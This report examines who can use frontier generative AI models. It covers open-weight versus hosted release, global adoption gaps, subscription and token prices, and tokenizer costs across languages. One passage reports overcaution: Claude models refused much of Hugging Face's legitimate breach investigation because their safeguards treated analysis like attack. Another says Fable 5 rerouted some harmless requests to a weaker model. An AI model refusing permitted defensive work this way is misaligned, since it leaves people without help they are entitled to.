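# Who Can Use the Most Capable Generative AI Models, and Does Open Release Narrow or Widen Social Divides?

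## What counts as access to a frontier model, and what counts as open?

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below a tenth, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review to which over 100 experts contributed.

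Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own machines and decide who may use them, for what and at what price. People disagree about which practice spreads the benefits more widely, and they often mean different things by "access" and by "open".

### Trained once, run many times

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers train a model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make later outputs slightly better. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a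 leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for data, skilled labour and compute (the chips and machine time needed to train or run a model).

A trained model is a file of weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from 2024, has 405 billion of them, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to load them in their original form at 810 gigabytes or more. That much data fits on an ordinary external hard drive and costs next to nothing to copy.

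Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and it uses compute every time. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, and companies bill by the token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which went on sale in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 5.6 cents. Harder questions tend to cost more, because many current models generate a long series of intermediate steps before the answer.

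Training a model is a large one-time cost, and running it adds a small cost at every use, which leaves a developer two options. It can give the model file away, since another copy costs almost nothing, and let the people who download it pay for their own inference. Or it can keep the file, run the model in data centres and charge for each token at a price that covers the machines and helps recover the cost of training.

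A developer can both sell hosted access to a model and release its weights. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23, 2026, at $2 and $10 per million tokens, and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights appeared as promised on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files. On the day the model went on sale, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above every rival that Willison listed except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

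### Six forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with a scale of six levels, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published in full. Later authors have divided the scale differently. Price and permission matter as much as technical form in determining who can use a model, so the version below gives the free tier its own row.

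In the table, *ask* means to send a request and get an answer, *adapt* means to train the model further for one's own purpose, *inspect* means to examine its parts, and *keep* means to go on using the same model whatever the developer does later. A developer may be able to *monitor* what people do with the model, *refuse* some requests or customers, and *withdraw* the model altogether.

| Form of release | Example | What the user can do | What the developer can still do |
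|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | An experimental OpenAI model of 2025 | Nothing | Everything |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Ask, once approved | Monitor, refuse, withdraw |
| Paid service | Claude Fable 5.2 | Ask; with some services, adapt | Monitor, refuse, withdraw |
| Free tier | The free version of ChatGPT | Ask, within limits | Monitor, refuse, withdraw |
| Downloadable weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ask, adapt, keep; inspect the weights only | Nothing, once a copy is out |
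| Full release with data and code | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 | Ask, adapt, keep; inspect how the model was made | Nothing, once a copy is out |

Outsiders know only what a company announces about its internal models. Bengio and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, when nobody outside the company could use it.

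Partner access may differ from general access only in its terms. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to all users, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

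Solaiman and colleagues found in early 2025 that most popular models have free tiers. The company that hosts the model pays for the inference, which partly explains their limits. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes and capabilities behind one chat window, so two people who both say in a survey that they use ChatGPT may be using quite different models.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, illustrates each of the developer's powers over a hosted model. Anthropic stored the traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose earlier contracts had promised no storage, as WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reported. It also sent requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. Then the US Commerce Department issued an export-control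 order that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fully offline, as Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts, and customers lost access regardless of what they had paid. The developer's government, as well as the developer, can therefore withdraw a hosted model.

A model can refuse to help people with legitimate aims. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in to its own systems in July 2026. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. The investigators then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which gave them useful information.

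Once a model's weights are public, no one can recall them. Hosting sites can delete the model, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version, so it has to take any precautions before release. For example, Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

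A licence can still forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce against someone who has a copy of the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

A model can be adapted by people who don't have its weights. For instance, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further on their own examples) through its service. But the adapted version stays on OpenAI's machines, so the customer can lose access to it, as with any other hosted model.

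### Why "open-weight" and "open source" differ

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, uses the term more strictly. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A typical open-weight release contains only the weights and some code to run them.

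A model can therefore fail the standard because parts are missing, because its licence restricts use, or both. According to the FAQ to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OLMo, Pythia and T5 were among the models that passed when volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok did not pass. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications. None of the models that passed is near the frontier today.

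The dispute is over the raw training data. The definition lets developers withhold data they cannot lawfully share, provided they describe it in detail. The Initiative argues that developers can often lawfully train on material they may not pass on, such as medical records or copyrighted text. Critics want all the data published. The Initiative answers that such a rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

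In May 2026, digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a non-binding vocabulary for degrees of openness. "Weights Available" describes a downloadable model whose licence restricts its use, and "Open Weights" describes one under a true open source licence. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and the data, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible. A top label applies where the developer publishes all the data. From here on, this report uses "open-weight" more broadly, for any model whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence.

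How much the missing data and code matter depends on the user. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that open weights let people answer "Can I run this?" and little else. Without the training data, he argues, researchers cannot study where a model's cultural assumptions come from or audit how fairly it represents different populations. That is a loss for groups the data neglect. But the freedom to rebuild a model is of little direct use to someone who could never pay to train it. Poorer users would mostly benefit indirectly, when a university or public body audits and rebuilds models for them. To use and adapt a model, people mainly need the weights.

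### Having access, using it well, gaining from it

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access. Release makes a model available, but access also requires the resources to run it or pay for it, an interface the person can use, and a model that works well enough for their purpose, for example in their own language. Someone may be legally free to download Kimi K3.1 Pro but have no machine that can run it.

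Researchers studying the spread of the internet faced a similar problem and came to distinguish three levels of digital divide, which also apply to AI.

An access gap is a difference between groups in whether they can use AI, how much they can use it, or which model they can use. The most visible gap is in whether people have access at all. There is also an access gap between a student on a free tier and a consultant with an unlimited subscription to a frontier model, even though both use AI.

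Besides access, using the model well takes a decent device, skill, time, training, and sometimes capital, which are called complements. People who know a subject can spot a wrong answer more easily than those who turn to the model because they do not know the subject.

A benefit gap is a difference in what groups gain, given their access. Suppose two shopkeepers have the same subscription, use it equally well, and end up with equally good plans for expansion, but only one can get a bank loan and so earns more by the end of the year. Publishing a model's weights could shrink an access gap while the benefit gap stays the same or grows.

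Whether AI narrows or widens an income gap also depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose a poor group starts with 10 units of income and a rich group with 100, and AI brings the poor group 5 more and the rich group 20 more. Both groups are better off, and the difference between their incomes has grown from 90 to 105. But the poor group's income rose by 50 percent and the rich group's by only 20 percent, so the ratio between them fell from ten to one to eight to one. The same figures could therefore support either the claim that AI helps the poor most or the claim that it widens the gap.

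If we measure only the distance between groups, we can also mistake a loss of access for progress. When Fable 5 went offline, the gap between people who could afford it and people who could not disappeared for a while, but nobody in the poorer group was any better off.

From here on, "narrows" and "widens" refer to the gap between groups, and this report also gives each group's absolute gain where the evidence allows. Many studies give only percentages, but a larger percentage gain for the weaker group does not necessarily mean the gap shrank, because that also depends on where the two groups started.

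## Who uses generative AI, and is the gap growing?

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. For the second quarter of 2026, it estimated 18.8 percent worldwide, 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, according to a September 2026 article on the Thai news site RYT9. The North here means rich industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea, and the South means developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

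The earlier rows in the table below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last column is the North's share divided by the South's.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
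| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Usage rates are rising in both the North and the South, and the gap between them has grown in every period. But most users live in the South, because most people do. The world average implies that of every 100 working-age people, about 20 live in the North and 80 in the South. About 6 of those in the North use AI, compared with about 13 of those in the South.

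Individual countries also differ widely from the two averages. South Africa reached 23.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the South African site IT-Online. That was slightly above Japan's 22.5 percent, a figure from a Chinese summary of Microsoft's data, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States builds many of the frontier models but ranked 21st in use, at 31.3 percent, while the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent.

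### How the estimate works

Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker. It pools and anonymises these records, then adjusts them for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, share of people with internet access, and population. The adjustments are necessary because the records cover only some of a country's devices and omit people without internet access.

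Microsoft can observe AI use on some people's computers, but it has to estimate how many people who own only a phone use AI too, and a wrong estimate shifts the national figure. The errors are probably largest in poor countries, where fewer people own a computer and the figure depends more on these estimates. The true gap is smaller than the table shows if people there use chatbots on their phones more than Microsoft assumes, and larger if they use them less.

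The measure is also coarse. It counts a person who tried a free chatbot once the same as an engineer who works with a paid frontier model all day, and it excludes people over 64. The table therefore shows only gaps in whether people use AI, not in how much they use it or which model they get.

### Would a late start look like this?

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt them at first, then many do within a short time, and growth slows when few non-users remain. If poor countries follow the same curve as rich ones but start later, the gap between them will widen for years and then close without intervention.

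The next table shows an invented case in which 80 percent of people in each region eventually use AI, and the South is always one step behind the North. At each step, the ratio of users to people still to join doubles.

| Step | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 8.9% | 7.1 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 26.7% | 16.0% | 10.7 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 13.3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 53.3% | 40.0% | 13.3 | 1.33 |
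| 5 | 64.0% | 53.3% | 10.7 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 71.1% | 64.0% | 7.1 | 1.11 |

The gap between the two shares grows until they add up to the ceiling, here 80 percent, and then shrinks. But the ratio of the larger share to the smaller falls from the start. Percentage growth on this kind of curve slows as the share rises, so the region that is further behind always has the higher percentage growth.

In mid-2026, the user share was 28.8 percent in the North and 16.2 percent in the South, close to step 2. At this stage, we should therefore expect the gap in percentage points to widen even if the South eventually catches up completely. Microsoft's statement that adoption in the North grew "more than twice as fast" in early 2026 also refers to percentage points, with a rise of 2.8 in the North and 1.3 in the South. In relative terms, the North's user share grew by 11 percent and the South's by 9 percent.

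The second comparison is more worrying. If the South were only following the North's adoption curve with a delay, its percentage growth should have been higher than the North's, and the ratio of North to South should have fallen. Instead, the ratio rose from 1.75 to 1.79. If we fit the delayed curve to the figures for the first half of 2025, the South should have been at about 17 percent when the North reached 28.8 percent, whether adoption levels off at 80 or 100 percent, but it was at 16.2 percent.

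So far, then, the South is not simply repeating the North's path a little later. But this is weak evidence of a lasting divide. The shortfall is less than one percentage point, and the estimate could easily be off by that much. Nearly all of the rise in the ratio happened between late 2025 and early 2026. In the following quarter the ratio slipped to 1.78, a change that could be due to rounding. Each region is also an average of many countries at different stages, so it may not follow an S-curve even if every country in it does.

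If the shortfall is real, there are at least two possible explanations. The South's curve may level off below the North's, in which case the ratio would never fall to one. Or the North may have pulled ahead temporarily, for example because of the surge in South Korea and Japan, which both count as North.

A lower ceiling is plausible because many people in the South cannot get online. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South. This implies that about 31 percent of people with internet access in the North used AI in early 2026, compared with 23 percent in the South. Counting only people with internet access lowers the ratio of Northern to Southern use from 1.79 to 1.30. The calculation is partly circular because Microsoft used internet penetration to build its estimates of AI use, but it suggests that a large part of the divide is older than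 generative AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity supply, connectivity and skills among the barriers to adoption.

Which countries seem to be gaining most also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a percentage. The ten countries with the largest percentage-point gains in the second half of 2025 were all high-income. But Microsoft's list of countries with the fastest percentage growth since mid-2025 includes Laos, at 31 percent, and Cambodia and Kyrgyzstan, at about 25 percent each.

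### Richer countries use Claude more

Anthropic publishes a different measure, based on conversations with its own model, Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria. Unlike Microsoft's measure, this index reflects how much people use AI as well as whether they use it.

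Across all countries, the index is about 0.7 percent higher for every 1 percent more GDP per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the GDP per person of another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10 to the power 0.7 is 5.0), and a country with twice the GDP per person would use it about 1.6 times as much.

Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of its *Economic Index*, concluded that income is a good explanation for why AI use differs across countries. The *Financial Times* said in its headline about the report that rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. A reanalysis of the same data, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), disputes both the conclusion and the headline.

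The reanalysis splits the countries into three income groups and fits a separate line to each. It also drops the Seychelles, whose index is many times higher than any comparable country's, probably because people elsewhere route their internet traffic through it. Among the 37 remaining middle-income countries, 1 percent more income goes with only 0.44 percent more use, and income explains about 17 percent of the variation.

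The low 17 percent is weaker evidence against the importance of income than it looks. Countries within one income group have similar incomes by definition, so income cannot explain much of the difference between them, even if it explains much of the difference between Nigeria and Singapore. The flatter slope is stronger evidence, because narrowing the range of incomes should not by itself flatten the line. It suggests that other things matter more in the middle of the range, perhaps schooling, internet connections or the local popularity of a competitor.

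The index has a serious problem in that it leaves out people who use only competing products, such as someone who uses ChatGPT every day but never Claude. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and publishes its model weights. Microsoft estimates its market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, and estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to DeepSeek being free, not requiring a credit card, and being promoted by Chinese firms such as Huawei. A low Claude score in an African country may therefore be partly due to people choosing a cheaper alternative.

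The reanalysis makes a sound point about the headline. Anthropic did not estimate the effect of AI on any country's wages, investment or output, so its report cannot show that living standards will diverge. It does show that use is very unequal and is higher in richer countries. Microsoft's figures show the same broad pattern and cover many more products.

The two companies' data also show roughly the same recent trend. Anthropic found no change in the concentration of use across countries between August and November 2025. Over those three months, the reanalysis found growth of 26 percent in the typical high-income country, 22 percent in the typical low-income country and only 14 percent in the typical middle-income country. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that in Anthropic's data for February 2026, the 20 countries with the highest use per person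 accounted for 48 percent of use after adjusting for population, up from 45 percent. Microsoft's ratio rose the same winter. Because the two measures have quite different weaknesses and both moved towards the leading countries, measurement error alone is a less likely explanation, though both series are short.

### Inside countries

Within the United States, by contrast, the same data show that Claude use became more even across states between August and November 2025. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state uses Claude equally per person and approaches 1 when one state accounts for nearly all use, fell from 0.37 to 0.32.

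Anthropic also estimated how fast states' use of Claude was approaching the national average. In its simplest calculation, the gap between a state and the average, measured in logarithms, shrank by about 23 percent every three months. At that pace, a state that used Claude twice as much as the average would be about 28 percent above it after a year and 9 percent after two. By comparison, important twentieth-century technologies took around half a century to spread evenly across the country.

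Use across states probably did become more even, because the Gini coefficient fell, though noise could explain some of the apparent convergence. A state with an unusually high reading in August will tend to have a more ordinary one in November, even if nothing has changed. But noise would also push other states up to unusual readings in November, leaving the overall spread about the same. Anthropic projected equal use across states in two to five years and warned that it could not rule out a much slower pace. With the February data, it raised the projection to five to nine years.

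Income predicts use less clearly among US states than among countries. Among states, occupation matters more than income. A state whose share of computer and mathematical workers is 1 percent higher has about 0.36 percent more Claude use per person, and this share alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the differences between states. In November 2025, the five states with the most use had half of the country's Claude use and 38 percent of its working-age population.

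Average use of generative AI can converge across states while large gaps remain among people within each state. On the podcast Tools and Weapons, Microsoft's chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, described big disparities within the United States, including between urban and rural areas.

The tasks people bring to Claude give some indication of who uses it. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations in Anthropic's chat service and nearly half of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to the model. Across occupations, the tasks people brought to Claude required more education than work in the economy as a whole. This is consistent with programmers and other educated office workers being the heaviest users, but the evidence is indirect because Anthropic classified conversations rather than people. A request to fix a computer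 program could come from a well-paid engineer or a teenager learning to code, and the task does not reveal the user's gender.

The mix of users seems to be broadening. The Decoder reports that the share of personal requests rose from 35 to 42 percent between November and February. The average task matched work that pays $47.90 an hour in the United States, down slightly from $49.30. Newcomers were more likely to ask about sports scores or party food, while experienced users brought more complex work.

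A similar sequence may be under way between countries. Personal use is most common in rich countries, while coursework makes up its largest share of use in the poorest. Anthropic's explanation is that the first users in a poor country are mostly students and technical workers with a specific purpose, and that casual users come later. If so, the 0.2 for Nigeria averages a small group who may use Claude heavily with a large majority who do not use it at all. Use could then become more unequal within a poor country while the country catches up with richer ones.

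### What better Japanese and Korean changed

Someone who can afford a chatbot and has a good connection may still have little use for it if it makes mistakes in their language. Microsoft's main example is Japan, which had money, electricity and internet access but ranked only 56th in AI use in the first half of 2025. By early 2026 it had climbed to 48th, and the share of people using AI there had grown by 34 percent. In the next quarter the share rose from 22.5 to 24.7 percent, the largest proportional gain of any country, according to 凤凰网.

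Over the preceding years the models had become much better at Japanese. Microsoft cites MMLU, a test of exam-style questions from many subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, answered 70 percent correctly in English and 50 percent in Japanese. GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 89 and 80 percent, which cut the gap from 20 points to 9. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87 percent in Japanese and 85 percent in English. Accuracy on Japanese professional exams, including those for doctors, rose from about 51 percent with earlier models to over 90 percent with recent ones.

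The sequence was similar in South Korea. On a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. GPT-3.5 was the best model on the free tier at the time, so Koreans who did not pay were limited to the model that scored 16. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later.

These cases make language a plausible cause, but we can't determine from them how much of the growth it explains. The newer models were better at almost everything, including in English, and use rose nearly everywhere. Korea also had other reasons for a surge in 2025. The government was pushing AI into schools and public services, and in April, ChatGPT images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli spread across Korean social media and brought in millions of new users. Microsoft also chose Japan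 and Korea because their numbers had jumped, and after any jump it is easy to find something that improved beforehand.

A fairer test would compare countries where the models' language support improved at different times. Microsoft has not published one, but its list of fast-growing countries suggests that use can grow quickly without such an improvement. El Salvador's share of users grew by 26 percent while Japan's grew by 34 percent, and the models already handled Spanish, El Salvador's main language, well. Good language support is also not enough by itself to put a country at the top, since the United States ranks 21st.

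More likely, people use AI less when it performs poorly in their language, and fixing this helps most where the other conditions for use are already in place. Japan and South Korea had those conditions. They also have large bodies of written text for developers to train on, which many African and Asian languages lack. Microsoft calls the Korean case an encouraging sign for such languages, and the multilingual version of the MMLU test now includes Swahili and Yoruba. Better answers in Yoruba would be useful to Nigerians who are already online, even if the answers cost the same, but would not directly help the third of people in the Global South who have no internet access.

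## What do the best models cost, and who is priced out?

Microsoft's adoption figures don't show which model people use, and that depends largely on what they pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell monthly subscriptions to their chat apps, and each plan has its own models and limits. They also charge businesses and programmers by the token for requests sent from other software.

### What each plan buys

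OpenAI's smallest model is Luna, its mid-sized model for everyday work is Sol, and its frontier model is Astra. The table shows what ChatGPT subscribers got in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. The price of the Go plan comes from Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026).

| Plan | Price per month | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Luna |
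| Go | $8 | Luna, with more images, file uploads and data analysis |
| Plus | $20 | Sol in chat, Astra for agent work |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Sol and Astra in chat, with more use at each price |

In August 2025, free ChatGPT users could send ten messages every five hours to GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, before the service switched them to a smaller model, as BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) reported. A year later, OpenAI removed the cap on text chats but restricted free accounts to the smallest of its new models, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). The change helps someone with many ordinary questions but hurts someone with a single hard problem each week. Free users' answers may still have improved, since a small model from 2026 could well be better than a flagship from 2025.

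ChatGPT shows ads to free users but not to Plus subscribers. OpenAI defended the ads in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* as a way to keep its free and cheap plans available.

Anthropic charges more for its best model, Fable. As of late November 2026, free users get Anthropic's two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku. The Pro plan, at $20 a month in the United States, adds the larger Opus and a programming agent called Claude Code, but Pro subscribers must buy extra credits to use Fable. The cheapest plan that includes Fable is Max, which costs $100 according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* Google includes Gemini 4 Carbon, one of its strongest models, in its mid-priced Pro plan, and charges $99.99 for 5 times as much use or $199.99 for 20 times as much.

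These prices are much harder to afford in some countries than in others. GDP per person in 2024 was roughly $85,000 in the United States, $2,700 in India and $1,000 in Nigeria. The next table shows the price of a year's subscription as a share of GDP per person in each country.

| Monthly price | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| $20 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 24% |
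| $100 | 1.4% | 44% | 120% |
| $200 | 2.8% | 89% | 240% |

In the United States, a plan that took 24 percent of average income would cost $1,700 a month. The table probably understates the burden on a typical person, because GDP includes company profits and public spending, and a few high earners raise the average.

Some companies charge less in poorer countries. Google's entry-level plan, AI Plus, costs $7.99 in the United States and ₹399 in India, roughly half as much, according to TaxHeal's *Google AI Subscriptions 2026* (2026). The Indian price is about 2 percent of average income there, but a $200 plan with a similar discount would still be 44 percent. Some people also lack a way to pay. Anthropic accepts credit cards but not bank transfers for its individual plans, while OpenAI began accepting MoMo, a Vietnamese mobile wallet, in October.

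### The price of one agent task

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running programs and correcting its mistakes. At each step it usually rereads much of what came before, so most of the tokens billed are input.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, a task that uses 4.5 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens would cost $56. The same task would cost $14 on GPT-6.2 Sol, priced at $2 and $10. On GPT-6 Luna, it would cost 70 cents at the prices in Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

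The real bill is often lower, because providers store text the model has already processed and charge much less to process it again. If 4 million of the input tokens are repeats, the task costs about $27 on Astra and $7 on Sol. The Astra bill is about a tenth of a day's average income in the United States, three and a half days' in India and nearly ten days' in Nigeria.

Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, so a user could run it four times for the price of one Astra attempt if each attempt used the same number of tokens. Sol would then be the cheaper way to get a good result as long as it succeeded more than a quarter as often as Astra. But the user would need the skill to recognise a good result and the time to check several attempts.

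Subscriptions can be far cheaper than paying by the token. Tulane University's *AI's Widening Digital Divide* describes a person running two agents on a $100-a-month Claude subscription who could have paid thousands of dollars at token prices. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped outside agent software from drawing on subscriptions, but its own agents still can. Subscription pricing favours people who can commit $100 every month, because someone who can afford only an occasional task pays the full price per token.

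### Cheaper tokens, bigger bills

The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. According to Stanford's AI Index, the lowest price for a model that matched GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam questions fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 280-fold drop. Advisor Perspectives' *The Real AI Revolution Is Accessibility* (2025) describes this drop as turning a luxury into a mass-market tool.

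The price of OpenAI's flagship, by contrast, rose during 2026. The table shows what the same five-million-token task would cost at each model's list prices, with no discount for repeated text. The two oldest prices come from AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.2* and gentic.news, and the September price comes from Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the task |
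|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | $5 | $30 | $38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $56 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | $2 | $10 | $14 |

The price of OpenAI's flagship model nearly quadrupled in a year. But a customer with the same budget could move from GPT-5.2 to the much newer GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI also sold a far more expensive Pro version of GPT-5.2, and compared with that version, the price of its best model did not rise.

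The bill also depends on how many tokens are used. Analysts at the consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450 percent (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). At half the price and 5.5 times the tokens, the bill is 2.75 times as large. Companies ran more agents, gave them longer tasks and moved to newer models as they came out. Economists call this kind of growth in use after a fall in cost the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

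Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with less output. Whether a customer's bill rises depends mostly on whether they give the models more work.

By late summer, many American companies had started to economise. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Developers had cut prices, and customers had switched to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 percent in about a month, and some employers now steer staff away from them by default. Uber has capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month.

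The heaviest spenders still spend far more than everyone else. The top 1 percent of companies on Ramp spend about $7,200 per employee per month, which over a year comes to slightly more than US GDP per person.

### The same sentence costs more in some languages

A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces, called tokens, that were common in the text used to build it. A common English word is often a single token, but words from a language that was rare in that text break into many small tokens, and the customer pays for each one.

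When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages with its old and new tokenizers.

| Language | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer | New count relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 1.9 |

With the old tokenizer, the Telugu greeting cost almost six times as much as the English one. The new tokenizer reduced this to almost double. Much of the penalty therefore came from a design choice that developers can change. These ratios are rough because they come from one greeting, and they vary between models. OpenAI's list also had no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, a broader 2023 study by Petrov and colleagues, found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many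 tokens in one language as in another.

Extra tokens can also affect people who don't pay by the token, by making answers slower and using up allowances faster on any plan that measures computing work. Google, for instance, sets its Gemini limits by the complexity of the request and the length of the chat.

### Who waits when chips are scarce

Each answer uses chips that could be serving another customer. When a developer doesn't have enough chips, it can raise prices, make people wait, or give them less use or a weaker model. Shortages usually affect people on cheap plans first. Of Anthropic's individual plans, only the two most expensive include priority at busy times. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* says Plus subscribers get priority, while its *What is ChatGPT Go?* says Go users may face temporary restrictions during high demand.

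Companies also charge for speed. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster. OpenAI discounts Astra by 40 percent for customers who accept a wait of up to eight hours. That would cut the $56 task to about $34, which helps people who are short of money but can wait.

AI companies both tightened and loosened subscribers' limits during 2026. In April, Anthropic briefly tested removing Claude Code from the $20 plan for about 2 percent of new subscribers. In May, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying users and stopped slowing down Pro and Max users at peak hours, according to Zenken's *Claude Usage Limits Explained* (2026). OpenAI dropped its five-hour limits in July, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026) reported. Subscribers still can't count on a fixed allowance, because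 Anthropic reserves the right to add further caps to manage capacity, even on the $100 plan.

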